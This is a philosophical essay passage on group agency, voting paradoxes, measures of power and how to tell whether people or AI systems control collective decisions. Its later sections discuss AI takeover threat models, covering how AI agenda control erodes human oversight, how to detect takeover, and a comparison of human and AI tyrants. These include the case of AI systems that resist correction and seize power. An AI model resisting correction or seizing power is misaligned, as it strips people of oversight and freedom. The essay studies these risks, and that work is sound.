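Christian List and Philip Pettit made the stronger claim in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are themselves agents. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on both. A shipping company can meet these conditions, since it records where its ships are, aims at a profit, and reroutes ships when fuel prices rise. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents, and List argues that if we can't explain firms' behaviour otherwise, we have a provisional reason to think they really are agents. Acting together isn't enough to make a group an agent. When workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers.

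List compares such groups with AI systems. Both are agents distinct from any individual human, and a company is in a sense an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Both can also do harm for which no individual fully answers. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the law did not treat the company itself as a responsible agent, and it held no individual responsible to a fitting extent. List would hold companies responsible in such cases, and perhaps some AI systems too. (He also proposes letting autonomous AI systems make high-stakes decisions only if they can reason morally or someone has agreed to take on the liability, a condition that *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* disputes.)

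Unlike an AI system, a company is made up of people, so what its members think and do determines what it does. A group of humans can therefore always be said to settle its own decisions, even if no single member does. People only design and start an AI system, and its engineers' opinions don't determine what it does next. So in a group of humans and AI systems, the decision could change because an AI system's view did, even if every human's view stayed the same.

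List sets aside groups that mix humans and AI systems, and philosophers are still debating them. The programme for the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* opens with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group can be blameworthy.

### Which conditions could an AI system meet?

In this example, a programmer and a coding assistant spend an afternoon repairing a program. The table lists the conditions beside what the assistant could plausibly do, assuming that a state counts as an intention if it plays the role that intentions play in people.

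| Condition | Could the assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| It intends that the two of them repair the program (Bratman) | Perhaps, but it could do the work while intending only to finish its own task |
| Its plans fit the programmer's, and it adjusts to her (Bratman) | Largely, since it can revise its steps when she changes hers |
| Each keeps the intention only while the other does (Bratman) | It will usually stop if she does, but she might carry on without it |
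| Each can know what the other intends (Bratman) | Doubtful, since she can't easily check what it is aiming at |
| It can owe her something and hold her to what she owes it (Gilbert) | No, if it isn't a moral agent |
| The pair represents facts, has goals and acts on them (List and Pettit) | Possibly, if they keep a joint plan that guides what both of them do |

The third row can change with time. If the programmer forgets how the program works, she may be unable to carry on without the assistant. Each then depends on the other as Bratman requires, but only because she has lost an alternative. His account describes how partners depend on each other, not whether the dependence is healthy.

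Bratman also restricts his theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) excludes an orchestra with a conductor and a school trip led by a teacher. The ruler who may dismiss her system has authority over it, so she is more like the conductor than a traveller on the way to Boston.

### Partner, child or police dog?

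In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that the relationship is hierarchical but still calls it a collaboration. He compares a child who plays while her parents watch with a child who rakes leaves because her parents asked her to and make sure she does it properly. The first child is acting on her own, but Nyholm regards the raking as something parent and child do together, even if the child does most of the work. He thinks a self-driving car is like the second child, because people choose its destination and can stop it or change how it drives. The human starts, supervises and manages the work, so the partners in this collaboration are not equal.

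Nyholm uses the idea to work out who is responsible. If an adult plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who carries the gun, the adult is responsible. By the same reasoning, the person supervising a car on autopilot is responsible for how it drives, or the engineers are responsible if they monitor and update it.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees about who is responsible but denies that the car and its passenger act together. On Bratman's account, each would have to intend that *they* drive home. The passenger may intend only to use the car to get home, and the car only to reach the address, and the journey would go just as well. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro extended Bratman's account to groups with a boss, in which the subordinate intends to make the boss's orders part of its own plan, but this still requires a shared intention, so it doesn't cover the car and passenger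 either. Gilbert's account would exclude the car because it can't have obligations, and Searle's because he regards the relevant intentions as biological.

Köhler thinks we should compare the car to a police dog. A dog acts on its own to some extent, but the officer uses it as an instrument. The trainer must train the dog well and warn the officer about the risks, and the officer must not set it on bystanders.

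Köhler shows that a machine can be useful to people without acting together with them, but this leaves open whether some machines do act together with people. He grants that an AI system might meet Bratman's conditions. A coding assistant that asks what the programmer will do next and plans around the answer comes closer to meeting them than the car in his example.

The dispute matters less for control than it seems to, because both philosophers start from systems that humans supervise. Nyholm says his analysis applies to machines that people can stop or update, and he accepts that losing that ability could create real responsibility gaps. Calling the human a supervisor therefore can't establish that she is in control. The adult in the bank robbery would be to blame even if the child panicked and fired before he could speak, but he would not have decided whether anyone was shot.

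Nyholm locates responsibility by asking who can stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands how it works. These questions can have different answers. In one of his examples, the owner decides where the car goes and the company that updates it decides how it gets there.

### A vote with two people and an AI system

Suppose an AI system is a full voting member of a group. Ana, Ben and the system must decide whether to close a bridge. The rule is to close it if it is unsafe (P) and traffic can take another route (Q).

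| Member | P: the bridge is unsafe | Q: there is another route | P and Q: close the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| AI system | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member's view is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". If the three vote on P and Q separately and then apply the rule, they close the bridge, and the group ends up with a view that only Ana holds. If they vote directly on closing it, it stays open, although a majority accepts each reason for closing it. An agent needs consistent beliefs to act on, so a group that is to act as an agent can't adopt the majority's answer to every question. List and Pettit concluded from results like this that a group's view on a question is not usually a function, such as the majority, of its members' views on that question.

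If each member answered both questions by tossing a coin, the paradox would occur about 9% of the time, in 6 of the 64 possible patterns of answers.

The procedure also changes who has power. A member is *pivotal* if changing that member's vote alone would change the outcome. When the group votes on the reasons, all three are pivotal. Ben could keep the bridge open by denying that it is unsafe, and the system could do so by denying that there is another route, even if it believed there was one. When the group votes directly on closing the bridge, Ben and the system are pivotal, but Ana is not. Given these three views, whoever chooses the procedure decides whether the bridge closes.

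With a third condition, the group can do something that every member opposes. Suppose the rule also requires that repairs can start soon (R). If each member rejects a different one of P, Q and R, each condition passes by two votes to one. The group then closes the bridge, although Ana, Ben and the system all think it should stay open.

### Counting who is enough to decide

Another way to study mixed groups is to ask whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, uses this question to measure how far people still determine collective decisions. Its central concept is the *decisive coalition*, a set of members whose agreement is enough to fix the group's decision. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive if any member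 left.

They propose three metrics: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AI systems they contain. On a board of seven that decides by four votes, any four members form a minimal coalition, so there are 35. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems take over seats.

| Board | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones | Fewest humans in any of them |
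|---|---|---|---|
| 7 people | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 6 people, 1 AI system | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 people, 3 AI systems | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 people, 4 AI systems | 35 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, people still hold a majority of the seats, but they can outvote the AI systems only if all four agree. The first AI seat removes 20 of the 35 all-human coalitions, more than any later seat removes.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways that human agency erodes. The table illustrates *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems join the deciding group. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part. If two of seven people left and nobody replaced them, three votes would be enough to decide instead of four. In *AI agenda control*, the system has no vote but influences which options the human voters see, as an adviser can. Counting seats on the board would not reveal this, since all 35 minimal coalitions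 would still be human.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An older theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow helps explain why power might concentrate this way. Suppose a group ranks three or more options consistently, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how its members rank those two. Arrow proved that one member must then be decisive on everything. One proof shows that when two coalitions are decisive, the members they share are together decisive too, so a decisive coalition can be cut down until a single member remains.

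The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting, which breaks one of its conditions. On the board of seven, members 1 to 4 are decisive and so are members 4 to 7, but member 4 alone is not. The drawback is that the majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) attributes the theorem's dictator to the condition about ranking two options at a time, whose main purpose is to stop people from manipulating the result through the agenda.

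Humans can still be in control in the end state. If a board of seven people can act only unanimously, the whole board is the single minimal coalition for every choice, and it is entirely human. A single human dictator also fits the description. The end state is therefore a warning about AI only when the metric of composition shows that few or no humans belong to the coalition.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might not regain control after an AI takeover. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from many institutions at once would be costly. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each system handles. Override rates alone can't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones,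 so the time people have to decide is the more useful sign.

### One model in three seats

The table counts each AI seat separately, but AI systems running the same model may vote alike. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate at first, so a few parties could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. It adds that voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but may have no such check on these systems.

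The board of seven shows the effect of voting alike. If all the members vote independently, for any one member the other six can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. That member is pivotal when those six split three against three, which happens in 20 of the 64 cases, or 31 percent.

Now suppose three seats run one model and always vote together. The other four seats are held by people, who can vote in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The bloc is pivotal unless all four people agree, so it is pivotal in 14 of 16 cases, or 87.5 percent. For each person, the other three people and the bloc can also vote in 16 ways. That person is pivotal only when the other three people all vote against the bloc, which happens in 2 of 16 cases, or 12.5 percent. The bloc has three times as many votes as a person but is pivotal seven times as often.

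These figures assume that each person and the bloc vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. Members of real boards often agree more than this assumption implies. If each of the four people votes yes with probability 0.9, the bloc is pivotal in only 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ ≈ 34 percent of cases. If the people always divide two against two along party lines, the bloc decides every vote. Copies of one model may also disagree if they have different instructions or files, and different models may agree if their developers trained them on similar data.

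Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions when the stakes are high. Suppose a motion needs four votes, including at least two from people. If the bloc and each person vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, the bloc is then pivotal in 10 of 16 cases instead of 14, and each person in 4 instead of 2. But the board also finds it harder to act, since motions pass in 12 of the 32 possible voting patterns instead of 16.

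A model can gain power without holding a bloc of seats on any one board. If it held one seat on each of 1,000 boards like the first, it would be pivotal on about 310 of them at any time. It would have no more power on each board than a person with one seat, but no person could sit on all 1,000.

### "The team controls it"

Sometimes it is enough to say that a group is in control. If someone asks whether the board or the transport minister controls bus fares, and four board members together can change the fares but the minister can't, the answer is the board, even though no member could change them alone.

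Saying that the team is in control doesn't settle whether people or AI systems are, because the team contains both. We also have to look at whose agreement is enough for a decision, who chose the procedure, and whose votes would change if the facts or someone's wishes changed.

People can also use group decisions to control an AI system that isn't a member of the group. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat the AI system as a voting rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome. They want the public to have a say at each stage of development, from whether to build the system at all to the data and goals used in training. Suppose seven people vote by majority on a rule for how a system should weigh urgency against waiting time when it assigns hospital beds. Each person's vote decides whether the rule passes in 20 of the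 64 ways the other six can vote, and the system has no vote. But the system still interprets the rule in every case the voters didn't foresee, so people also need a way to check and revise the results. Bachmann and colleagues accept that someone must decide how much each group's preferences should count, and think people should settle that democratically too.

The ruler and her system can form a team in a thin sense. The system writes a draft, and it becomes a decision when she signs it. She can also decide alone by writing her own, as she does about five times a year, but the system can't decide without her. She therefore belongs to every decisive coalition, so human control looks safe by the metric of composition, although that metric counts her signature whether or not she read the draft.

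The same problem can arise on a board with no AI members. Suppose all seven members are people, but three of them always follow the same AI assistant's voting advice. All 35 minimal coalitions formally contain only people, but the assistant's advice is pivotal in 14 of the 16 ways the other four members can vote, just as if it held the three seats. An observer who suspected this could change the assistant's advice on a few minor votes and see whether the three members' votes changed too.

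## Is there always a fact about who is in control?

Suppose an observer could run any experiment in the case of the signing ruler, changing the ruler's wishes, the firm's instructions and the system's briefings one at a time to see how the decisions changed. If control is *determinate*, she would then know who had it. If control is *graded*, she would know how much each party had, but there might be no point at which influence became control. If control is sometimes *indeterminate*, she could know what the ruler, the firm and the system would do in any circumstances, and there might still be no fact about which of them was in control.

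### The case for each answer

People can be wrong about who is in control, which suggests that there is a fact to be wrong about. On the Day of the Dupes, the courtiers who congratulated Marie de' Medici's allies believed she had persuaded her son, Louis XIII, to dismiss Richelieu. They were mistaken before the king announced his decision, and they would have been mistaken even if he had died that night without announcing anything. Whether he would have dismissed Richelieu didn't depend on what anyone believed. Control and neglect can look identical for years, as in the dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, but that shows only that the facts are hard to find.

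This argument shows that there are facts about what would have happened if someone had wanted something else, but not that those facts always identify one party as being in control. Someone still has to decide which changes matter and how large a response counts as control.

People who think control comes in degrees can point out that most of the tests give numbers. Dahl's measure of power runs from −1 to 1, and a driver can have a great deal of control on a dry road and very little on ice. When a parent teaches a child to ride a bicycle, the parent loosens their grip on the saddle over an afternoon. We can understand what happened even though there is no exact moment when control passed from the parent to the child.

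Treating control as a matter of degree answers this question only if the different measures rank cases in the same order, and sometimes they don't. When the ruler's system improved, her control rose by one measure and fell by another. The outcomes matching her wishes rose from about 90 in 100 to 96, while the decisions over which she had real authority fell from about 33 to 11.

The argument for indeterminacy is that some questions have no answer even when we know all the facts. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such questions *empty*. In his example, a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't cover this case, there is no further fact about whether it is the same club. Similarly, two observers might agree about everything that would change the ruler's decisions and still disagree about who controls those decisions.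 But they may disagree because the question is vague, so we should try to make it more precise before concluding that it has no answer.

### Different tests, different verdicts

The table applies the tests to the ruler, using the invented figures from earlier examples.

| Test | Result | Who seems to be in control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences do the outcomes satisfy? | 90 of 100 match hers | The ruler |
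| How much does she gain by trying? | 5 more matches than by signing blindly | Hardly the ruler |
| How often does she override the system? | 5 drafts in 100 | No verdict |
| Who could stop a decision? | She could, and so could the firm, parliament or a court | At least four parties |
| Who knows enough to choose? | She judges 33 drafts, and the system's proposal prevails in 67 | Mostly the system |
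| Who set the goal? | She supplies 3.3 bits of a road-safety policy and the system 6.6 | Both |
| Whose change of mind moves the outcome? | 74 roads change with the voters she wants to please, 20 with the system's points | Mostly the ruler |
| Whose reasons do the drafts track? | Responsiveness is 0.90 to the firm and 0.70 to her | The firm, then the ruler |
| Who understands the system and accepts responsibility? | She and the engineers each do half | Nobody |
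| Whose agreement is enough to decide? | Every decisive coalition includes her | The ruler |

Some of these verdicts are compatible because they concern different things. The ruler controls whether a draft becomes law, and the system controls much of what the draft contains. She may control road policy when she tells the system what voters want, while the firm controls how the system writes about software regulation. An observer who asks who controls the content of the fuel tax can ignore the row about who could stop the tax.

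Other conflicts remain after we make the question precise. The first two rows both measure how far the ruler gets her way, but only one includes the agreement she would have had without trying. Whether to include it depends on why the system agrees with her.

### Five definitions of power

Political scientists faced this problem long before it arose for AI systems. Riker applied five definitions of power, including Dahl's, to a group of three equal members who can't affect one another.

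| Definition | What it measures | Power of each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | Share of voting orders in which a person casts the deciding vote | One third |
| James March, a political scientist | How far a person's choice narrows the possible outcomes | Equal, but with no number |
| Dahl | How much A's order changes the probability that B complies | Zero |
| Dorwin Cartwright, a psychologist | The strongest net force A can exert on B | Zero |
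| Georg Karlsson, a sociologist | The gap between the best and worst rewards A can give B | Zero |

The same change can also increase a person's power under one definition and reduce it under another. A greater capacity to punish others gives someone more power in Karlsson's sense, but the others may unite against the threat, which leaves that person with less power over outcomes.

Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of cause. In the first, a cause is a recipe for producing a result, with everything else taken for granted. Heat causes iron to glow because we can make iron glow by heating it. In the second, a cause is the full set of conditions that are necessary and sufficient for the result. Under Karlsson's definition, having power means having a recipe for affecting another person, so nobody has power if no recipe exists. Shapley and Shubik's definition divides the whole outcome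 among the participants. Their shares always add up to one, so someone must have power whenever there is an outcome.

Whether somebody is always in control therefore depends partly on which definition of control we choose. The definition that divides the whole outcome among the parties fails when applied too widely, because it implies that someone would be in control even when an inattentive ruler signs whatever a bankrupt firm's frozen system proposes.

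Even measures that share an idea of cause can assign different amounts of power. Suppose three members of a committee have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs a majority. Shapley and Shubik's measure gives them powers of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Riker's measure counts how often each member belongs to the group that has formed when the motion passes, whichever member joined last. The largest member belongs in all six voting orders and the others in four each, so their powers are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Both measures rank the largest member first and the other two equal. But the largest member has four times the power of either colleague by Shapley and Shubik's measure, and one and a half times by Riker's.

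Riker was first inclined to drop the concept of power altogether, but he settled for asking writers to state which idea of cause their definition uses. This is good advice, though it clarifies the disagreement without removing it. Someone who wants to change the ruler's decisions needs a recipe, while someone who wants to explain them needs the full set of conditions.

### Control of what, and for how long?

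Who is in control also depends on the level we ask about, as in the delivery company that Chin and colleagues describe, and on the period. OpenAI did not control what its agents did on 12 July, at the height of the attack on Hugging Face, but in August it did control whether training of its latest models continued, since it stopped the training and later restarted it. Whether OpenAI was in control that summer is therefore at least two questions, each with a reasonably clear answer.

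The measurement period also matters for the signing ruler. Suppose she reverses her wishes and the system takes six months to adapt. During those months 15 percent of its drafts suit her, and afterwards 75 percent do. An observer who measures only the first month finds 15 percent. Over the first year the figure is (15 + 75)/2 = 45 percent, and over five years it is (0.5 × 15 + 4.5 × 75)/5 = 69 percent. If control means getting a suitable draft at least 60 percent of the time, she is in control over five years but not over one. Both figures are equally accurate, but a ruler facing an election in eleven months would care about the shorter period.

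It can also be unclear who belongs to a party. Chin and colleagues give the example of mathematics as a field, which includes professors but may or may not include retired mathematicians or people who do mathematics in other departments. If professors and retired mathematicians would vote differently on a rule, whether "the mathematicians" decided it may depend on who counts as a mathematician. Researchers doing a causal study of the ruler have a similar choice, because they can treat the trained system as a separate party or as part of the firm that trains it.

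### Where control begins

Even if we fix the party, the level and the period, we still need a threshold. Chin and colleagues mention that engineers may require a machine to work within its limits 95 percent of the time. With 90 matching outcomes out of 100, the ruler would fail that standard but just pass a 90 percent one. With 89 she would fail both, though it is hard to believe that one tax decision determines whether she is in control.

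The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On his view, a collection of sand becomes a heap at an exact number of grains. If he is right, the ruler likewise gains control at an exact number of matching outcomes, so there is always a fact about who is in control. His view preserves ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. But it is hard to see what could put the boundary at 87 instead of 88, since people have never used the word "control" precisely enough to distinguish them.

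For most purposes we can report the number and leave out the word "control". A minister learns more from "Seventy percent of the drafts follow her new wishes within a year" than from "she is mostly in control". This doesn't work when an institution, such as a court, has to give a yes-or-no answer about whether someone is in control.

### Causes that cannot be shared out

Control may not divide into shares, though people often want to know what share each party had. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (first published in 1974, reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two men each lay bricks to build a wall, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks. But when one man makes the mortar and his partner does the bricklaying, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin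 thought it equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. When causes interact, it is impossible to say how much of a single result each one produced.

The philosopher Elliott Sober developed this argument in 1988. For example, in Newton's physics, the gravitational and electrical forces on a particle add up, so we can say how much of its acceleration each produces. But the gravitational force between two bodies depends on the product of their masses, so nobody can say how much of it comes from each mass.

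Suppose the ruler and her system together produce a result worth 10. We can try to find each one's share by removing one at a time and seeing how much is lost.

| How they combine | Ruler alone | System alone | Together | Lost without the ruler | Lost without the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 10 (100%) |
| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
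| Their effects add | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 4 (40%) |

Removing each party in turn and measuring how much the outcome changes gives sensible shares of control only when the parties' effects are additive. If the outcome requires both parties, removing either one eliminates it, so each gets a share of 100 percent and the total is 200 percent. If either party alone is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both shares are zero.

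*The Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 and which underlies his and Shubik's voting measure, always gives shares that add up. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. With two parties,

ruler's share = ½ × [ruler alone + (together − system alone)].

If their effects add, she gets ½ × [6 + (10 − 4)] = 6 and the system gets 4. If both are needed, she gets ½ × [0 + 10] = 5. If either alone is enough, she gets ½ × [10 + 0] = 5. So the method gives an equal split both when the result depends entirely on her and when she makes no difference. Someone asking about control most needs to tell these two cases apart.

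Shapley proved that his method is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole, parties who contribute in the same way must get equal shares, a party that never adds anything must get nothing, and the shares from two separate tasks must add up when the tasks are combined. These are good rules for dividing a profit or a bill, where people have to divide the whole amount. But requiring the shares to add up assumes that the whole can be divided, so the method can't be evidence that it can. When the parties' effects add, every reasonable method gives the same shares, so those shares are a real finding, but when the effects interact, the shares are only a convention.

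How much Shapley's method stipulates varies from case to case. In the speed-camera example, 90 roads got cameras in an ordinary year. The number fell to 16 when only the voters turned against cameras, and to 70 when only the firm doubled the system's points for lower limits. Suppose both happen and only 6 roads get cameras, so 84 are lost. The voters' change of mind accounts for 74 of these if it comes first and 64 if it comes second. The new points account for 20 if they come first and 10 if they come second. Shapley's method takes the midpoints, 69 and 15, but the ranges alone show that the voters mattered much more.

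The ranges are much wider for the ruler who depends on her system. With the system, her decisions have a net score of 80, and with only her remaining staff they would score 20. The system alone scores 0, since nothing takes effect without her signature. Her share can therefore be anywhere from 20 to 80, and the system's from 0 to 60. Shapley's method gives her 50 and the system 30. If she had kept her old staff, with whom her decisions could score 70, the method would give her 75 and the system 5. The system's share grows from 5 to 30 because she let people go, although its drafts are the same.

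Researchers often avoid the problem by studying variation among many cases. According to Northcott's *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), it is widely accepted that crediting either genes or environment for a single person's trait makes no sense, but one of them may account for more of the variation in a population. Lewontin warned that what accounts for variation is a different question, and that its answer depends on the population. Genes account for none of the variation among people who share the same genes, however much those genes matter. Similarly, if the ruler's wishes never changed last year, they account for none of the variation among that year's drafts, though every draft might have changed if she had changed her mind.

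Statisticians are still looking for ways to divide responsibility for an outcome after it happens. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for dividing it between two risk factors by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Such comparisons can show whether both factors were needed or either alone would have been enough. If both were needed, dividing responsibility between them requires a further rule.

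But control doesn't have to divide into shares that add up to one. Ana and Ben, for example, each had a power of 0.95 over their trip to Boston. Lewontin thought that geneticists should study the *norm of reaction*, a table of the results that each combination of genes and environment would produce. An observer could make the same kind of table for the ruler, listing what would happen under each combination of her wishes and the firm's instructions. Every entry could be a fact even if there is no fact about what percentage of the result is due to her.

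### How courts draw the line

International courts have had to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. Their term "effective control" is narrower than the capacity to settle an outcome, because it concerns whether the state directed particular acts.

In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for rebels known as the contras. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held the United States responsible for arming, training and financing the rebels, but not for the killings, torture and kidnappings that Nicaragua said they had committed. To be responsible for those acts, the United States would have needed effective control, meaning that it "directed or enforced the perpetration" of them. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*,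 reads this as requiring either orders for the specific operations or force to make the rebels carry them out. The ICJ did count the acts of another group, Latin American operatives whom American officers paid and instructed directly, as acts of the United States.

The United States was not a single party with a single will in this case. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* discusses a guerrilla warfare manual that the CIA supplied to the rebels, which advised "neutralizing" local officials. It quotes a congressional committee's finding that most CIA officials learned of the manual from the news, and that the agency lacked adequate command and control of the whole covert operation. Someone asking whether the United States controlled the rebels would first have to ask how far Washington controlled the CIA.

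The United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower threshold in the 1999 appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia, because that would make the war international. IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a collection of the tribunal's rulings, gives the test for an organised armed group, which requires only *overall control* by the state. The state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as pay, arm or train it, but it need not choose targets or order each operation. The tribunal reasoned that an organised group has a chain of command, so its members normally follow the group's standards instead of acting on their own. For a private individual, it still required specific instructions or the state's public approval after the act.

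The table shows what the two thresholds imply.

| What the state does | Effective control (*Nicaragua*) | Overall control (*Tadić*) |
|---|---|---|
| Pays, arms and trains the group | No | No |
| Also helps to plan its military campaign | No | Yes |
| Orders or enforces the particular crime | Yes | Yes |

The tests came into conflict when Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide. In 2007 the ICJ found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but applied the test of effective control and held that their acts were not Serbia's. It said the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international, but stretched a state's responsibility too far. The tribunal had found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the same army. The two rulings concerned different years and different legal questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but much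 of the difference in outcome came from the ICJ's higher threshold for control.

Cassese, a judge in the *Tadić* appeal, objected that the ICJ had never shown that states and courts followed its stricter test for armed groups, and that the test would let states escape responsibility by acting through others. Awn Al-Khasawneh, the ICJ's vice-president, dissented. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), he thought overall control was enough when a state and a group shared an ethnicity and a criminal purpose. Both men disagreed with the majority partly about evidence, but mostly about what the law should require.

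The purposes of the legal rules openly influenced the thresholds. In a later case, the tribunal defended its less rigorous standard by saying that it gave civilians more protection. That is a good reason to adopt a legal rule, but it isn't evidence about how much control Yugoslavia had.

The ICJ also found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide. It ordered no compensation, because it could not conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would have been prevented if Serbia had tried. A state can therefore breach a duty to use its influence even if nobody can show that using it would have changed the outcome.

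By analogy, suppose the ruler sets the year's priorities and pays for the system, but gives instructions about the content of only 5 of the 100 drafts. Under a standard like effective control, she would get credit for the content of those 5, while under one like overall control she would get credit for all 100, because she helped to plan the programme. Courts need not accept the analogy, but it shows how much can depend on the threshold even when the facts stay the same.

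### Which cases have an answer?

Many cases are clear in practice, because every reasonable test gives the same answer or because the question is narrow enough. The master who would have stopped his slave from planting anything but beans controls what grows in the garden. Nobody controls the roads once the firm is bankrupt and the ruler has stopped reading. If Cigna's doctors did spend 1.2 seconds on each refusal, they didn't decide those claims on their merits, whatever threshold we choose. Other cases have an answer that outsiders don't know. They could learn who decides Albanian tenders from the contract files and by checking whether awards change when officials, or the software, recommend someone else.

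Control is a matter of degree when one party's wishes only partly determine the outcome. The ruler's responsiveness score of 0.70 is one example, and a judge whose release decisions follow an algorithm more closely before an election is another. A useful answer in these cases gives a number, the period it covers, and the comparison behind it. If both sides accept the number and still disagree, they disagree about the threshold for control, and they can settle that only by agreeing on what the threshold is for.

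Cases that may have no answer are rarer. One is when we ask what share of control each party had over an outcome that needed both of them. Another is when two measures of control rank the same years in opposite orders and nobody can give a reason to prefer either measure. Cases where we can't infer a party's preferences from its behaviour are less clear, because its preferences may be hidden, or it may have no definite ones.

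The hardest case may be one in which each party has shaped the other. Suppose the ruler has worked with the system for ten years. The firm has trained it on her decisions, and she has learned most of what she knows about taxation from its briefings. If she changed her mind about fuel tax tomorrow, the system's drafts would change too, which suggests that she is in control. But she would now want a different tax if a different system had briefed her from the start, which suggests that the system or the firm behind it is in control. An observer could in principle confirm both claims. To name one party, the observer would have to choose between imagining a change tomorrow and imagining one ten years ago, and there may be no fact about those ten years that makes either choice the right one.

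## Does the answer matter for judging a catastrophe?

Suppose that over three years the ruler signs decrees that postpone elections, close the courts that object and send 20,000 people to prison. The AI system drafted every decree. Investigators later find that the drafts reflected her fear of unrest, and that this fear came from the system's briefings. They can't agree on whether she or the system was in control, and there may be no correct answer.

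Whether their disagreement matters depends on why they want an answer, because each purpose requires different facts. They might want to know how bad the catastrophe is, how likely people are to regain their freedom, what would have prevented the catastrophe, or whom to blame.

### How bad is it?

How bad a catastrophe already is depends mostly on how many people have died, how many have lost their freedom, and for how long. Prisoners are just as confined whether humans or AI systems ordered their arrest. Who is in control matters more for what happens next, because rulers with different motives will use the same power differently.

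Davidson (2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes over for itself. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note published by Forethought, he leans towards the view that the person would be the worse tyrant.

Davidson points out that people fall far short of their own moral standards. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty when they brought an advantage, and people still often gain from selfish behaviour. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to reward, and can monitor a system's actions and even its reasoning far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. He also thinks human rulers are more likely to hurt people out of sadism or revenge. An AI system able to seize power would probably be very competent and so make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a person who followed AI advice could do equally well.

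But the average person doesn't try to take over the world, so we have to compare the people and AI systems that would. Suppose we give each an invented score from 0 to 10 for how well they would use absolute power.

| | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 80 in 100 score 9, and 20 score 0 | 50 in 100 score 7, and 50 score 4 |
| Average of all | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Average if only those below 5 seize power | 0 | 4 |
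| Average if seizing power is unrelated to the score | 7.2 | 5.5 |

The AI systems are better on average but vary more, so if only the bad ones seize power, they make worse rulers than people do. Davidson accepts that this is a reason to worry more about AI, but he thinks that whether an AI system seizes power depends mainly on whether its training taught it to cooperate and accept correction, and only partly on whether its goals are good. In that case, the figure for AI systems that seize power is between 0 and 7.2. He also suspects that the people who seize power are unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, which would lower the human figure.

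Readers challenged him in the comments on the version of the note posted to the forum LessWrong, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone, because an AI system that seizes power has goals its makers didn't intend, and many such goals would lead to human extinction, which almost no competent person wants. Another answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test whether that is true of people. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace almost everyone. Someone replied that most of what people want, beyond their physical needs, involves other people, even if they only want to see those people cower.

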